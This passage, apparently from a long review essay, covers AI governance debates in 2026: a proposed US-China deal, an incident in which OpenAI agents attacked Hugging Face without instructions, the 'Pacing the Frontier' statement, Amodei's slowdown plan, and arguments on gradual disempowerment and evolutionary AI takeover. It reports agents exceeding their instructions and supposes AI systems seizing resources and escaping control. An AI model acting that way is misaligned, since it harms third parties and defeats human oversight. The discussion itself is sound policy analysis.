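*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) argues that giving China access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing but put off Washington, which could find the deal unacceptable. If the deal instead preserved a large American lead, China would see it as an attempt to hold China back. Even if both governments feared losing control of AI, they might not be able to agree on who should be ahead.

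Inspectors can confirm what is happening in a data centre, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that the plan has no real procedure for deciding whether it should continue. For example, if American scientists judged a new training method safe and Chinese scientists judged it dangerous, the two countries could be deadlocked even though each could see exactly what the other was doing.

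### The warnings of 2026

Christiano had expected warning signs to alarm people before a catastrophe, while Yudkowsky had used the Covid-19 pandemic to argue that people would respond badly to them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, which tested both predictions. Less serious incidents occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

OpenAI responded within weeks. It deactivated and encrypted a research model involved in the attack and restricted access to it, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the company also paused parts of its work on its most advanced models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for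 much longer". In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called such behaviour a "warning shot" and asked the companies to coordinate on a slower pace.

The pause is good evidence that a warning can change what a company does, at least for a while. It is weaker evidence that companies will notice the next warning in time, because Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, which people hailed as a "generational leap", in early September.

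Concern about speed predated the attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. One reason was that AI was writing a growing share of its code. Plan A also came out before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Because the attack strengthened an existing movement, it is hard to say how people would have reacted to the attack alone.

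The US government had already intervened. In April Anthropic revealed that one of its models could find serious flaws in widely used software, and the Trump administration began to control access to new systems. Officials later had Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. The government responded quickly to a visible danger, but its measures mainly limited who could use the models, so a company could still use a restricted model to speed up its own research.

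### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of several rival AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might advance faster and faster, beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow AI progress.

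The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) describes the statement as a request for the ability to slow down. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement launched with 1,134 signatures, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reports, and soon had more than 1,200. Signatories included Pachocki and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

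The signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of the staff at Google and its AI company DeepMind, according to a rough count in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). But many were senior, and they came from companies that compete fiercely.

They asked for government help because a company that slows down alone may lose to rivals that keep racing, and it can get ahead by racing if they slow down. Each company may therefore race even if all of them would prefer to go slower together. Inspections could change this by letting each company see that the others had slowed down too.

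Soares thought the statement was too mild. Its first sentence described a dramatically better future as "not guaranteed", while experts disagreed about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation was 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, officials would close it immediately. Mowshowitz shared some of these complaints but thought a stronger statement would have attracted fewer signatures.

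### An extra year or two

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents could do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) reports that he warned more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

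He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. Companies would use the time to improve alignment, test their models more thoroughly, study what happens inside them, and run their operations more carefully. He called current models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well. Soares had made a similar point to Altman in 2023, saying that researchers could learn from existing systems without building stronger ones.

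Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check how models were trained as well as how the finished models behaved. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law might otherwise prevent such an agreement. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

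Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026) reports that Musk doubted research would slow and suggested that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Like OpenAI's gradual releases, withholding abilities would do little about an AI that escapes control inside the company.

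President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, 2026, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to restrict China's AI development and protect American dominance (Alberto, 2026). Amodei did want to restrict China's access to advanced chips and stop its companies from copying American models, because he thought a slowdown must not let China take the lead. The terms he offered China were therefore nearly the opposite of those offered by the Plan A forecasters.

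Trump's objection reflects a fear that slowing down helps less careful rivals. How much it helps them depends on where they get their ideas. Suppose an American company is a year ahead of a Chinese one and then slows to half speed. If the Chinese company makes all its own discoveries, it catches up in two years. If half its progress comes from copying the American company, it slows down too and needs four years. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so he recommends that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

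In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. He argued that the risk from AI is not fixed, because it depends on how carefully developers train their systems and whether they hold back a system when something looks wrong.

### How a slow takeoff could still end badly

Even a successful slowdown might leave people with little influence over their future. Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI takes over more of the work, these institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. Christiano had described people losing control to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, but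 Kulveit and colleagues' argument could apply even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

A government that depends on income tax needs citizens who can work and are willing to pay. If nearly all its money came from AI companies, a general strike would cost it little. People could still vote, but they would have lost one of their main ways of pressuring the government. Plan A would create similar conditions, with 92% of Americans out of paid work and dependent on a dividend that politicians could cut.

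The plan's supporters reply that people would have time to repair their institutions. Publishing how companies train AI would make it harder for anyone to build systems with hidden loyalties, and competition among many suppliers would keep a few companies from controlling everything. Alexander adds that voters and officials could use trustworthy AI forecasters to judge policies. But people would still need to understand and debate what they are told, and Kokotajlo expects this to keep social change much slower than AI thinking. People would also have to secure their rights while they still had the power to insist on them. Bostrom made a similar point in 2014 about laws to help workers replaced by brain emulations.

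*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) assumes that takeoff is smooth, experiments on weaker AI are informative, defences stop any system that tries to improve itself explosively, and the first superintelligent systems are fairly kind to people. Even so, its author guesses that most biological humans would die or die out within 10 to 80 years unless somebody builds permanent safeguards early.

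The danger is a kind of evolution in which AI systems can copy and modify themselves, and those that seize more resources leave more copies. Suppose 1% of AI systems double their resources every year, while the rest increase theirs by 50%. The fast-growing group would control half of all resources after 16 years and 98% after 30. If being kind to people slowed growth, the kindness of early systems would not protect people for long. AI also thinks so much faster than people do that AI societies might go through thousands of years' worth of change in a few decades.

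The author compares people's position to that of the native creatures in *Factorio*, a computer game about building factories. The author tried to leave the creatures alone, but the most convenient oil lay under one of their colonies, and destroying them became more and more tempting. Empires have often treated weaker peoples this way, although both sides were human. The comparison shows how a power can do harm without hating anyone, but it doesn't show that well-designed AI systems would give in to the temptation.

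The author admitted to being very uncertain and agreed that superintelligent systems might prevent this outcome by cooperating, but only if they did so before the more aggressive systems became dominant. Someone else objected that AI might be well aligned even if nobody could prove it in advance. The author accepted this as a different position, which the post had not tried to refute.

Another critic doubted that anybody could design permanent safeguards now. A person who saw an early steam engine in 1712 might have guessed that it would power ships and mills, but could not have planned for nuclear weapons or the internet. The critic feared that trying to control the distant future would concentrate power among the people in charge today, and preferred to deal with problems as they appeared. A longer takeoff suits that approach because more of the problems would appear while people could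 still address them.

One commenter thought it hardly mattered whether takeoff lasted five months, five years or twenty years, because people would end up without power in any case. The commenter still supported halting AI because every year of delay would give people another year of life, and compared superintelligence to a fatal cancer, where treatment can only add good years.
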